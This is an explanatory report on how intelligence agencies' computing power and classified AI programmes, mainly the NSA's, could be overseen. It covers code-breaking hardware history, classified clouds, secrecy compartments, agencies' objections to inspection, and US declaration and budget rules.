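# Overseeing intelligence agencies' computing power and classified AI programmes

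## What intelligence agencies compute and what oversight means

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that collect and interpret information, much of it in secret, about foreign states, armed groups and other possible threats. They have used computers heavily since the first ones were built. The US National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes that protect them, and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does the same for Britain. Both now also use artificial intelligence (AI). Oversight of this computing means that someone outside an agency's line of command can examine what machines the agency has, how it uses them and whether it obeys the law, and can get faults corrected. Nearly everything an overseer would need to examine is secret. Public information comes mostly from the United States and Britain. Bellaby notes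 in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (2024) that agencies there rely on universities and companies to develop AI with them, and have published some information about it as a result.

### What the computers are for

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, brings in far more than people can read. In the mid-1950s the NSA took in 37 tons of intercepts a month, according to a history of its own computing that it declassified in 2011. It spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a machine to sort them, which failed. Intercepts are now digital rather than on paper and tape, but the bottleneck, according to Bellaby, is still the processing and analysis that follow collection. Agencies use AI largely to ease that bottleneck. The NSA uses machine learning to analyse speech and text, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses it to pick out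 objects in satellite images, and a forecasting programme called EMBERS could mine up to 2,000 messages a second from social media and other open sources. In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that work now taking days or weeks would go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

Intelligence agencies use compute, meaning processing power for AI or other heavy calculation, for three different jobs: searching for encryption keys, training models and running them.

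A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. The crudest attack, brute force, is to try one key after another until readable text comes out. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would take about 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the 1977 US encryption standard. The same machine would need about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key. Code-breakers therefore look for mathematical weaknesses, guess the passwords that people tend to choose, or exploit badly made software to get around the cipher. Brute force becomes useful once one of these methods has cut the number of guesses to what a machine can manage.

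An AI model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would occupy several thousand modern AI chips for weeks, and the chips would need very fast links because they have to exchange results constantly.

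Running the finished model takes less compute per token than training it, at roughly two FLOP per parameter, but an agency that intercepts many messages has many tokens to process. If it runs a billion messages a day, each 500 tokens long, through the model just described, it uses about 10^23 FLOP a day. After two months, it has used as much compute to run the model as was needed to train it. An agency could thus need enormous compute without ever training a large model, and a rule that counted only training runs would not cover that use.

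The three jobs also need different hardware. Key search splits into independent pieces, so cheap, slow connections between chips are enough, whereas training a model requires fast ones. Running a model falls somewhere between. FLOP per second, the measure that AI policy uses, captures little of key search, because much of that work is shuffling and comparing bits. A code-breaking machine may therefore score low on this measure and still be the most capable code-breaking machine in the world.

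### Custom hardware, from the Bombe to WindsorGreen

Agencies began with machines built for a single task. During the Second World War, the National Cash Register company built the US Navy's version of the Bombe to attack messages encrypted with the German Enigma, and British engineers built Colossus to attack another German cipher machine, which they called Tunny. Colossus had many features of a modern computer, but by the NSA's account the American devices were not computers, because they had no memory and could do only what they were designed to do.

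Drawing on experience as an army code-breaker, Snyder (1977) reports in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that such custom hardware (machines or chips designed for one agency's task and not sold on the open market) was slow and expensive to build, and that sometimes the problem had disappeared before the machine was ready. Secrecy also meant that contractors had to get security clearances for their staff and guard their premises to make a product with no other buyers. After the war several firms refused the work, so a group of naval officers set up a company, Engineering Research Associates, to do it. In 1950 the company delivered ATLAS, a general-purpose computer that the Navy's code-breakers could reprogram for each new problem. The Army's ABNER followed in 1952. It had 31 basic instructions, and Snyder believed its designers were the first to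 emphasise operations other than arithmetic.

For the next few decades the agency commissioned some computers and bought others. IBM built it HARVEST, which ran from 1962 to 1976 and was over budget, slower than planned and hard to use. By 1968 the NSA had more than 100 computers covering five acres, probably the largest collection anywhere. It bought a Cray-1 supercomputer in 1976 and later paid $25 million for FROSTBURG, one of the first machines to spread a calculation over many processors at once. The Cray-1 and FROSTBURG were close to commercial products, so an outsider who knew the manufacturers' catalogues could have guessed fairly well what they did.

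The NSA also uses chips designed specifically for it, which it has described as "usually highly classified and produced in small, cost-efficient lots." From 1990, National Semiconductor ran a chip factory for the NSA at the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Rhea, in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, reported in the late 1990s that the plant had cost over $200 million and had about 150 designs in process at a time. Part of its job was making old components that commercial firms no longer wanted to produce. The agency still researches specialised electronics for high-performance computers, most recently in a partnership with the University of Notre Dame (NSA, 2024).

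The Intercept's *NYU accidentally exposed military code breaking computer project to entire internet* (2017) gives the fullest public account of a modern code-breaking machine, drawing on IBM papers left open on a university server. The papers describe WindsorGreen, the successor to a system called WindsorBlue. Each was built around a chip specialised for one sort of task. IBM expected the newer chip to deliver at least twice the performance from half the area, and the papers suggest that the machine could not have been ready before 2014. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, guessed from a cursory reading of the specifications that it was "many orders of magnitude" ahead of the fastest code-breaking machines Huang had known of. Huang also thought that even a hundredfold advantage would make little difference against longer keys, and that the machine would have been useful against older algorithms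 with known weaknesses. The papers name no particular agency, though the reviewers took it to be the NSA. GCHQ looked into buying a WindsorBlue, and Norway's intelligence service bought a machine based on it.

Nobody could find a system like this by counting the AI chips Nvidia sells, so an overseer who wants to know an agency's total computing power has to ask about custom hardware separately.

### Agency sites, classified clouds and bought models

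Agencies now use a mix of computing arrangements, but they still own large sites. The NSA broke ground on a $1.2 billion data centre in Utah in January 2011, with a million square feet of space and an expected permanent staff of only 100 to 200, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). Two years later it started a $792 million computing centre at Fort Meade, as Nextgov's *NSA's New Spy Facilities Are Seven Times Bigger Than the Pentagon* (2013) reported. The Department of Defense's *East Campus Reclaimed Water Team Nomination* (2019), an entry for an environmental award, includes a high-performance computing centre in the agency's plans for a 240-acre campus beside its headquarters.

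Intelligence agencies now do a growing share of their computing on hardware that companies own. In a commercial cloud, customers rent computing from a provider's data centres over the internet. A classified cloud offers much the same software from separate buildings with no internet connection, a separation known as an air gap. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud and staffs it around the clock with security-cleared US citizens. The cloud has several regions far apart, each with more than one data centre, so that a failure at one site does not stop the work. Secret and Top Secret material go to different regions. Amazon opened the first Top Secret region in 2014 and the first Secret one in 2017.

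The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began this with a $600 million contract for the whole US intelligence community, and in 2020 it brought in Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM alongside Amazon. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'* (2024) adds that the NSA has its own $10 billion contract with Amazon. The NSA's chief information officer said then that the agency was three or four years into moving its work to Amazon's cloud and was also bringing new data centres online. Amazon has since announced that it will invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for US government customers. That figure includes regions that serve civilian agencies with unclassified work, so it does not measure intelligence compute.

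Other firms are joining in. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the leading AI companies, agreed with the contractor Leidos to install its cloud inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where agencies keep and study their most secret material. CoreWeave provides the AI platform, and Leidos handles the security design and official approval, or accreditation, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

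The models increasingly come from outside too. According to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2026, the agencies run their classified AI mainly on Amazon's isolated networks. Those networks lacked the chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, which led to the $9 billion request. Amazon's classified service includes separate tools for training and adapting models and for running finished ones, so an agency can do either without its data leaving the secure network.

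An agency that buys a model may have to accept the seller's terms. The NSA's contract with the AI company Anthropic, as officials described it before it was final, would keep the model away from Americans' data. The government can also restrict a model's use. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An overseer may therefore find knowledge of a single system split among three organisations. The AI company knows how it trained the model, the cloud provider knows what hardware it runs on, and the agency knows what questions its analysts ask and what data they feed in. The NSA is also changing its structure, with a reorganisation reported in September that gives AI its own centre (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five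 'mission centers'*).

### How secrecy divides the people who might look

Governments classify information by the harm its release could do. The US uses three levels: Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may be trusted with material up to a given level.

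A clearance alone gives access to very little classified information. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the particular information. Agencies then divide information about sensitive sources and methods into compartments, each with its own access list. Special access programmes go further and exclude anyone who isn't individually named, whatever their clearance. Computer networks are separated in the same way. For example, the NSA's internal network has no physical connection to the one the US military uses for Secret material.

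Dividing secrets into compartments makes sense because a spy or a careless employee in one compartment can give away only what is in it. But an AI system tends to cut across compartments. It may draw on intercepts from one, satellite pictures from another and a model that a third group has adapted. An inspector with access to only one compartment would see part of the system and might be unable to tell how large the rest was.

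### What an overseer may want to know, and who can find out

There are three things an overseer may be after, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others.

Overseers have three things to establish. The first is how much compute an agency has: the number and type of chips, where they are and how much power they draw. Even outsiders can infer some of this from buildings and power lines. The second is what the agency uses the compute for, which is hard to tell from a building. In 2013 the NSA official responsible for its facilities called the Utah centre very transparent, "Only brick and mortar", which was accurate but didn't tell the public what the machines did. Commercial AI chips can switch from training models to running them in an afternoon, so overseers need job records or contracts to establish use, and their findings go out of date. The third is whether the AI systems work safely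 and lawfully. An overseer who knows about every chip and project still has to test the systems, check which data went into them and see what analysts did with the results. Bellaby adds that even a model's developers may be unable to follow how it reaches its answer.

Five kinds of check might supply answers. The closest to the work is inside the executive and consists of agency lawyers and compliance staff, the ministers or president above them, and inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing within a department. In principle these people can see everything, but they belong to the same branch of government that gives the agency its orders, and they are only as well informed as the agency's records allow. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Department of Defense jointly evaluated the NSA's use of AI and found basic gaps in how it kept track of its AI capabilities, according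 to the ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group that was suing for the agency's AI records. This is a litigant's summary, but it counts against Bellaby's view that secrecy prevents both outside review and internal reflection, because people with access did review the NSA's use of AI. Secrecy did keep the public from learning much about that review.

Legislatures approve agencies' budgets and write the laws, usually through a small committee whose members are allowed to read secret documents. Because they approve the budgets, they are well placed to learn how much compute an agency buys and what the agency says it is for. They need technical staff with security clearances to learn whether a system works, and they depend a good deal on officials volunteering information nobody thought to ask for.

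Courts oversee intelligence agencies through individual cases, such as applications for surveillance warrants or complaints from people who believe an agency has broken the law. A court can examine in depth whether a particular practice is lawful, and its ruling binds the agency, unlike a committee's disapproval. But it will not compile an inventory of data centres or review a system that never comes up in a case.

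Independent experts, such as a commissioner with technical staff or a board of cleared specialists, are best equipped to find out whether an AI system does what the agency believes it does. They can read its logs and test it, provided the law gives them access to the system and not just to a briefing about it. Often they can only recommend changes, which someone else must order.

The remaining kind of check is inspection by an international body that answers to no single state. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, but no such body has authority over any intelligence agency's computers. Such a body could in principle count chips, measure power use and perhaps confirm that no very large training run was under way at a site. But to judge whether an agency used its AI lawfully, inspectors would have to learn whom it was watching, and no government has offered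 to share that information with foreigners.

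## Why agencies resist inspection by outsiders

Agencies that turn inspectors away usually say they are protecting "sources and methods", a phrase that covers everything from informants to chip designs. American law supports them. In a 2018 court filing, the Director of National Intelligence noted that Congress considers disclosing sources and methods potentially harmful and has told the director to protect them. But the phrase is too broad to determine what an inspector may see. It covers both a count of computers and a list of people under surveillance, although a foreign government would learn very different things from each.

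The more specific objections concern what inspectors would learn from hardware and records, what equipment they would bring, whose secrets they would come across and which governments they might be working for. Critics suspect that agencies also resist inspection to hide waste, failure and lawbreaking.

### What a code-breaking machine gives away

The case for keeping inspectors out is strongest at sites with custom code-breaking hardware. Unlike a general-purpose computer, a chip designed for one calculation has that calculation laid out in its circuits, so an engineer who studies the design can tell which problem the agency thought worth the expense. If the engineer also knows how many chips there are, they can easily calculate how large a problem the agency can solve.

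The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, built a small machine of this type in 1998 to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher, and published the design. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, the machine had more than 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 search units. Each unit tried a range of keys on two pieces of encrypted text and rejected any key that produced characters the operators had ruled out. An ordinary PC checked the few keys that remained.

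Suppose a foreign engineer had got hold of one of these chips without any explanation. The engineer could identify the cipher because the circuits carry out only DES. The filter shows that the operators needn't know any part of a message beforehand, only that it is, say, ordinary text. The engineer could also measure the speed, which O'Reilly's 1998 announcement of the book *Cracking DES* put at 2.5 million keys a second for each search unit. At that speed, 1,800 chips could test at most 108 billion keys a second. The machine actually tested 92 billion, with about 37,000 units running, so an outsider with the design and a chip count would have come within a fifth of the real figure.

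There are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible 56-bit keys. At 9 × 10^10 keys a second, trying them all takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. On average the right key turns up halfway through. EFF was luckier and won a public code-breaking contest after 56 hours, when it had tried about a quarter of the keys. For a 64-bit key the same machine would need six and a half years. Turning the calculation round gives the longest key that a machine can search completely:

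key length in bits = log₂ (number of chips × keys per second per chip × seconds available)

A foreign government that learned how many chips an agency has could work out which of its own keys the agency could break, and lengthen them. A rough count would be nearly as useful as an exact one, because an error of a factor of two changes the breakable key length by only one bit. EFF's machine could break a 61-bit key in a year, and one with a thousand times as many chips could break a 71-bit key in the same time.

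The argument gets weaker as keys get longer. Brute force is hopeless against 128-bit keys, so for well-made modern ciphers, an inspector's count of an agency's computers would only confirm the common belief that the agency can't break them this way. The count is sensitive where guessable passwords, old ciphers or a mathematical shortcut make the search feasible. If there is a shortcut, an inspector who doesn't know about it would learn little from the count.

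The leaked papers on WindsorGreen, the IBM machine, show how much an outsider can learn from a design alone. Çetin Kaya Koç, who runs a cryptography laboratory and read them for The Intercept, thought that, apart from some work in biology, such an expensive machine could only be for code-breaking. The reviewers had to guess which codes, and their guesses ranged from passwords to 1024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used cipher. The public saw only extracts, and Schneier (2017) complained in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine* that readers couldn't tell what key lengths the machine could handle or even which family of ciphers it was for. An inspector who only counted the cabinets would learn even less. The objection is therefore a good reason not to hand over chip designs, but a much weaker reason not to let inspectors count machines.

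Outsiders can also infer a lot about an agency without entering its buildings. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Alex Halderman, Nadia Heninger and twelve colleagues, offered an explanation of how the NSA was reading traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies and governments use between their offices. To set up such a link, two computers agree on a key by a method called Diffie-Hellman, which uses a large prime number that need not be secret. Most of these computers used the same few primes. After one enormous calculation on a prime, an attacker needs fairly little computation to break any connection that uses it.

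The researchers later estimated from chip prices that $13 million of custom hardware could process one 1024-bit prime a year, though they warned that parts of the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. A leaked budget showed a request for $247 million for "Cryptanalytic IT Systems" in 2013, and a leaked diagram showed VPN traffic going to a high-performance computer that sent back keys. The explanation fitted the evidence better than any other, but Halderman and Heninger admitted in *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015) that they could not prove it. The NSA could argue that an official count of its chips might have made the researchers nearly certain, and that VPN operators would then have changed their primes.

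### Why a weakness is worth hiding

In *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities*, a history published by the NSA, Boone and Hearn (2015) call cryptology an endeavour "where only first place counts." A way of breaking a cipher is useful to an agency mainly while its targets still trust the cipher. The hardware has to be private too. In the foreword to *Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) observed that thousands of borrowed computers can win a contest, but real code-breaking needs a machine "that you can protect from unwanted scrutiny."

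AI companies have run into the same problem. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. After consulting the US government closely about what to disclose, they also withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. The name of an algorithm would help an attacker even without a method, because mathematicians can spend years on a cipher without knowing whether it has a weakness, and the name would remove that doubt.

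Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody's messages at risk.

Outsiders could narrow down the names withheld in December. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that before the companies spoke, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Those are the two most common kinds of public-key encryption, so outsiders had a short list. The companies then disclosed that the new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and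 do not share the weaknesses. An inspector at an agency that knew the secret could perhaps shorten the list further, for instance by noticing new chips suited to elliptic-curve arithmetic.

The companies kept quiet to give defenders time, and urged everyone to switch to the new standards. An agency that wants to read foreign messages keeps quiet so that its targets won't switch, and it may have no planned date for disclosure. If its secret got out, it would probably lose its advantage more slowly than the argument for secrecy assumes. Diffie expected people to keep using DES for decades because they had spent so much on equipment. In 2015 *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular still accepted 512-bit keys, a relic of 1990s export rules that had kept foreign customers' encryption weak. The agency could also still break messages it had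 already recorded, whatever their senders did next.

But most careless website owners are not the people whose communications an agency most wants to read. At least some of those people are careful about security. According to a 2012 GCHQ document quoted by The Intercept, targets were using a much greater range of encryption and more sophisticated passwords.

### What job records show about targets

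Inspectors would like to use the records that computer centres keep of who ran which program, on what machines, for how long and on how much data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, so that inspectors can check that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. To make sure the register is accurate, inspectors might re-run a sample of the jobs in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak.

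Re-running a sample of jobs is the part of an inspection that troubles intelligence agencies most, because the inspector needs each job's input, which may be an intercepted phone call. Even records without the inputs can point to a target. If an agency spends a month transcribing speech in one dialect, starting the day after a coup, a reader of its records can guess whom it is listening to. If VPN operators learned that an agency had spent a year on calculations for one prime number, any who used that number would know to change it. Language models add to the risk because analysts type their questions in plain words, which the system may store. Agencies therefore have at least as much reason to resist inspection of commercial AI systems as of code-breaking machines.

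How much weight the agencies' objection deserves depends on what the inspector wants to know. Monthly totals of chip-hours for each kind of work might be enough to show whether a site has trained a very large model, and they would reveal little about targets. But a suspicious inspector might not believe the totals. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption and other outside measurements could reliably distinguish kinds of work when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive, and they call the shared data centre "a tall order". Totals also can't show whether surveillance was lawful, which is one reason to leave that judgment to the country's own overseers.

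### Foreign equipment and foreign inspectors

Some proposals for monitoring AI would put new devices inside the data centre. Scher and Thiergart discuss security cameras and a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. At an intelligence agency, that memory may hold decrypted messages. The agency would have to accept a device that foreigners had helped to design, give it access to some of the most secret data in the building, and let it report to someone outside. Even a power meter might reveal secrets. Paul Kocher, the main designer of EFF's machine, showed with colleagues soon afterwards that tiny variations in a chip's power use can reveal the cryptographic key it is using. Inspections have also been used for spying before, when American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the government there.

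This objection is strong against anything that touches the chips or stays in the building after the inspectors leave, but weak against a person who counts racks and writes down the number. For methods between those extremes, much depends on who builds the device and who may take it apart, and engineers have ideas about how to satisfy both sides.

A neutral body, however, recruits inspectors from its member states, including rivals of the country it is inspecting. An inspector may pass on what they see out of loyalty, for money, or because their home government can threaten their family. The host cannot vet inspectors as it vets its own staff, and they will still know what they saw after their contracts end. In an agreement between the United States and China, the case Scher and Thiergart mainly have in mind, the inspection has to convince the rival government itself.

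A host can ask to refuse particular inspectors, as states already can with nuclear inspectors. If it refuses everyone from rival countries, those countries have less reason to believe the findings. Citizenship also isn't much of a guarantee against leaks. Edward Snowden, who leaked the VPN diagram and the GCHQ document, was an American with a Top Secret clearance.

It seems safest for an agency to assume that every member government may eventually learn whatever a neutral inspector sees. That rules out showing inspectors chip designs or lists of targets, but not obviously the number of commercial chips in a building.

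### Secrets that belong to partners

Agencies get much of their material from foreign partners under the third-party rule. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2017) explains that a service receiving intelligence under this rule may not pass it on or use it for any purpose other than the one agreed. The rule protects the partner's sources and lets services trust each other enough to share intelligence. If an agency showed a partner's intercepts to inspectors, the partner might stop sharing material. The agency also can't waive the rule by itself, because the information belongs to the partner.

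Shared computing makes outside inspection harder. Norway's intelligence service bought a code-breaking computer based on an American design and, according to the leaked document behind The Intercept's account, joined the NSA in developing decryption software for it. Anyone who inspected the Norwegian machine closely would also be inspecting American methods. An AI model that several services have trained on pooled intercepts raises a similar problem, because nobody can reliably remove one service's contribution.

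Still, the rule covers less than agencies sometimes suggest. It restricts what they do with a partner's information, which does not include their own electricity bills or orders for AI chips. In some arrangements, according to a report by the Fundamental Rights Agency, the recipient need only ask the partner's permission before disclosing anything outside the intelligence community, though the partner may refuse. The same report found that services also use the rule to keep overseers away from any information about international cooperation, which goes much further than protecting a source requires. Several countries have had to debate domestically whether a national overseer even counts as a third party.

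Overseers have difficulty following data across borders. In 2015 the bodies that oversee intelligence in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began parallel inquiries into how their countries' services exchanged data on foreign fighters. The five bodies compared methods and conclusions but exchanged no classified information. In a joint statement published by the Norwegian body, EOS-utvalget (2018), they warned of an "oversight gap" in international cooperation.

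### Why ordinary AI chips are different

The objection about chip design largely disappears when an agency uses commercial AI chips. The manufacturer sells the same chips to banks and universities and publishes what they can do, so finding them in an agency's data centre shows only that the agency probably uses AI. Some of the secrets are in the software instead. A model that an agency has adapted with classified documents may repeat pieces of them, and an inspector with unrestricted use of the model might extract them.

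A chip count still shows capacity, but a target can do less with that information. The agency that uses 10^23 FLOP a day to run a billion messages through its model needs about 3,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A rival who learned this number would know roughly how much the agency could process with such a model, but not whose messages they were or whether the model interpreted them correctly. The rival would also have no simple defence to adjust in response, as it would with the length of an encryption key.

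The December findings complicate this distinction because general-purpose AI models, not custom code-breaking machines, found the weaknesses. If agencies can do the same, ordinary AI chips may become one of their main code-breaking tools. Agencies will then have more reason to hide how many chips they own, although a chip count still would not show which cipher had failed.

### Secrecy that protects the institution

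Critics reply that much of this secrecy keeps embarrassing facts from the public at home, and DES is one of their better examples. By EFF's account, American officials defended policies that kept encryption weak by claiming that governments could not read DES messages, or would need months and multimillion-dollar networks of computers to read one. EFF spent less than a year and $250,000 disproving the claim.

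Foreign governments had not needed such proof. In 1977, Diffie and the cryptographer Martin Hellman had published an estimate that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in a day, and any large intelligence service could have checked their arithmetic. The official position seems to have hidden little from foreign enemies, but American banks and companies were deciding whether to buy DES products.

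Halderman and Heninger saw a similar conflict in the VPN case, because the NSA has to protect American communications as well as read foreign ones. If they were right about how the NSA was breaking VPNs, other large governments could do the same to American companies. The agency recommended switching to elliptic curves, which would have helped. But people tend to ignore such advice when nobody explains the reason for it, and the NSA may have been unable to explain it without revealing how it was breaking VPNs.

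Secrecy can also stop a court from deciding whether surveillance is lawful. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over an interception programme called Upstream. Diaz (2021), writing for a federal appeals court, found that the lower court should not have rejected, without a trial, Wikimedia's evidence that it was under surveillance. The appeals court ended the case anyway, because it accepted that continuing would put state secrets at risk. The government had set out part of its reasoning in a classified declaration that Wikimedia could not read. ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA* gives Wikimedia's view that there was enough public evidence to continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so no court ruled on whether the surveillance of Wikimedia was legal. If the government was hiding a crime, secrecy protected it, though the case doesn't show that there was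 one.

The state secrets privilege, the doctrine involved here, has an awkward history. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces it to two leading Supreme Court cases. In the later one, from 1953, the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had carried secret equipment. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and gave no details of the equipment. A federal appeals court nevertheless declined in 2005 to treat the Air Force's original claim as fraud.

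None of this shows that secrecy *mostly* serves the institution. The known cases are a biased sample, because justified secrets may never come out. The agencies can't prove in public that their secrecy is mostly justified, either. Settling the question would require someone with a clearance to review a representative sample of what they keep secret.

### If the inspector is a cleared national

Several of the objections weaken when the inspector is a citizen with a security clearance who works for a national overseer. The objection about nationals of rival states no longer applies, and neither does most of the worry about equipment, since the inspector can use the agency's own terminals and leave everything in the building.

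Chip designs, machine counts and job records remain sensitive, because anyone who knows a secret can leak it. An inspector who moves between compartments would also know more than most of the agency's employees, and would be a tempting target for a foreign spy. These risks justify having few inspectors and vetting them carefully, but they are a weak reason to have none, given how many outsiders agencies already let in. IBM engineers designed WindsorGreen, some of them in jobs that needed a Top Secret clearance, and the papers leaked anyway. An agency that trusts a supplier's engineer with a machine will struggle to explain why an overseer's engineer can't see it. If it still refuses, the critics' explanation looks more likely.

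The third-party rule is the agencies' strongest argument. The United States has loosened its domestic equivalent, which used to require an agency to get permission before passing on another agency's secrets. The federal regulation *Sharing other-agency classified information* now generally lets the recipient share newer documents with another US agency or a cleared American body, unless the originator has marked them otherwise. Intelligence from foreign partners is still subject to their conditions. An American inspector might therefore be able to read what the CIA had given the NSA but need British permission to read what came from GCHQ.

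## Finding out what computing power and AI systems exist

An inspector with clearance and full access still needs to know what to inspect. The overseer should first ask the agency to declare its machines and AI systems. It can then compare the declaration with the agency's spending, and compare both with things that are hard to misstate, such as buildings and electricity use. Even an honest agency's declaration needs checking, because its own records may have gaps, as the NSA's records of its AI do.

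### What agencies have to declare

Most US federal agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year. An executive order began the practice in 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The lists leave out national security systems, the legal category for government computers used in intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons. Guidance from the White House budget office also excuses the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, so the NSA doesn't have to list even its payroll software, which is not a national security system.

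The case for the exemption resembles the one for hiding job records, because year-to-year changes in the lists could show a foreign service what an agency had started to look for. That risk is a good reason for an agency to keep its list secret, but it doesn't justify having no list.

Congress went some way towards requiring one in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, part of Public Law 119-60. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text of the main provision. The provision makes the lead AI official at each agency a "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". By 18 December 2026, a year after the law's enactment, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could re-use with little change. Agencies must adopt policies to promote sharing those systems, including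 the code and trained models, as far as protecting sources and methods allows. The head of each agency must also track and evaluate how well its AI performs, whether bought or built in-house, and the evaluation must cover safety and lawfulness.

The duty to track performance comes closest to requiring an inventory, because an agency can't track systems it hasn't listed. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the House and Senate committees expect agencies to document where a system's data came from if the information is readily available, keep testing the system in real conditions, decide in advance when to retrain or retire it, and monitor products after buying them. But the committees only "are of the view" that agencies should do this, whereas elsewhere in the statement they "direct" agencies to act.

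Section 6602 has larger gaps too. It doesn't mention chips, data centres or power, and it doesn't require agencies to send their evaluations to Congress. Its list of re-usable systems covers only common ones, so it would probably omit a tool built for a single secret programme, though overseers may have most reason to examine such a tool. The Senate's bill for the following year would add advance reports on novel uses of AI, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

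The same explanatory statement contains a better model for a hardware declaration, in a passage about secure mobile phones. The committees gave the head of each intelligence programme 90 days to report the name and purchase date of every system, how many employees use it, what it costs, what it can do and how highly classified it is. The report also had to cover agreements to use another agency's system, and systems still in development. Much the same form would work for AI hardware if it also covered the type and number of chips, the site, the owner and the power supply.

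An overseer would want a second list, of AI systems, showing each system's supplier, version, purpose, data and users, and the machines it runs on. Comparing the two lists exposes omissions in both. The agency would need to explain any large group of chips that no listed system uses, and any heavily used model with no declared machine to run it. Some special access programmes will be secret even from the official who compiles the lists, but the agency can at least state how many entries it has withheld and who holds them.

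The second list should include models that an agency is only testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models and wants access to "all" of them. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. By September the agency was reportedly spending billions of dollars on testing. Outsiders can't convert that sum into compute without a breakdown into chips, fees and staff. An inventory of systems in regular use might miss the testing altogether.

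Agencies don't always do what such laws require. An earlier authorization act directed the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The committees complained in the explanatory statement that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". Agencies may find it harder to ignore a committee that is deciding their next budget.

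### Following the money

American intelligence spending has two main parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves the government as a whole, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence the armed forces need for their own operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies. A 2007 law, which ODNI describes on its budget page, requires it to publish the total appropriated for the national programme within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. ODNI also publishes the total requested.

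Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national programme in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request was the same $81.9 billion for both 2026 and 2027, according to the Senate's reports and ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). For the military programme, the administration requested $33.6 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Congress appropriated $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

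Readers can learn almost nothing about computers from these totals. The White House approved a $9 billion request for AI chips and facilities by May 2026, about a month after ODNI published an unchanged total for 2027. The request equals 11% of that total, but nobody could have inferred it from the total alone.

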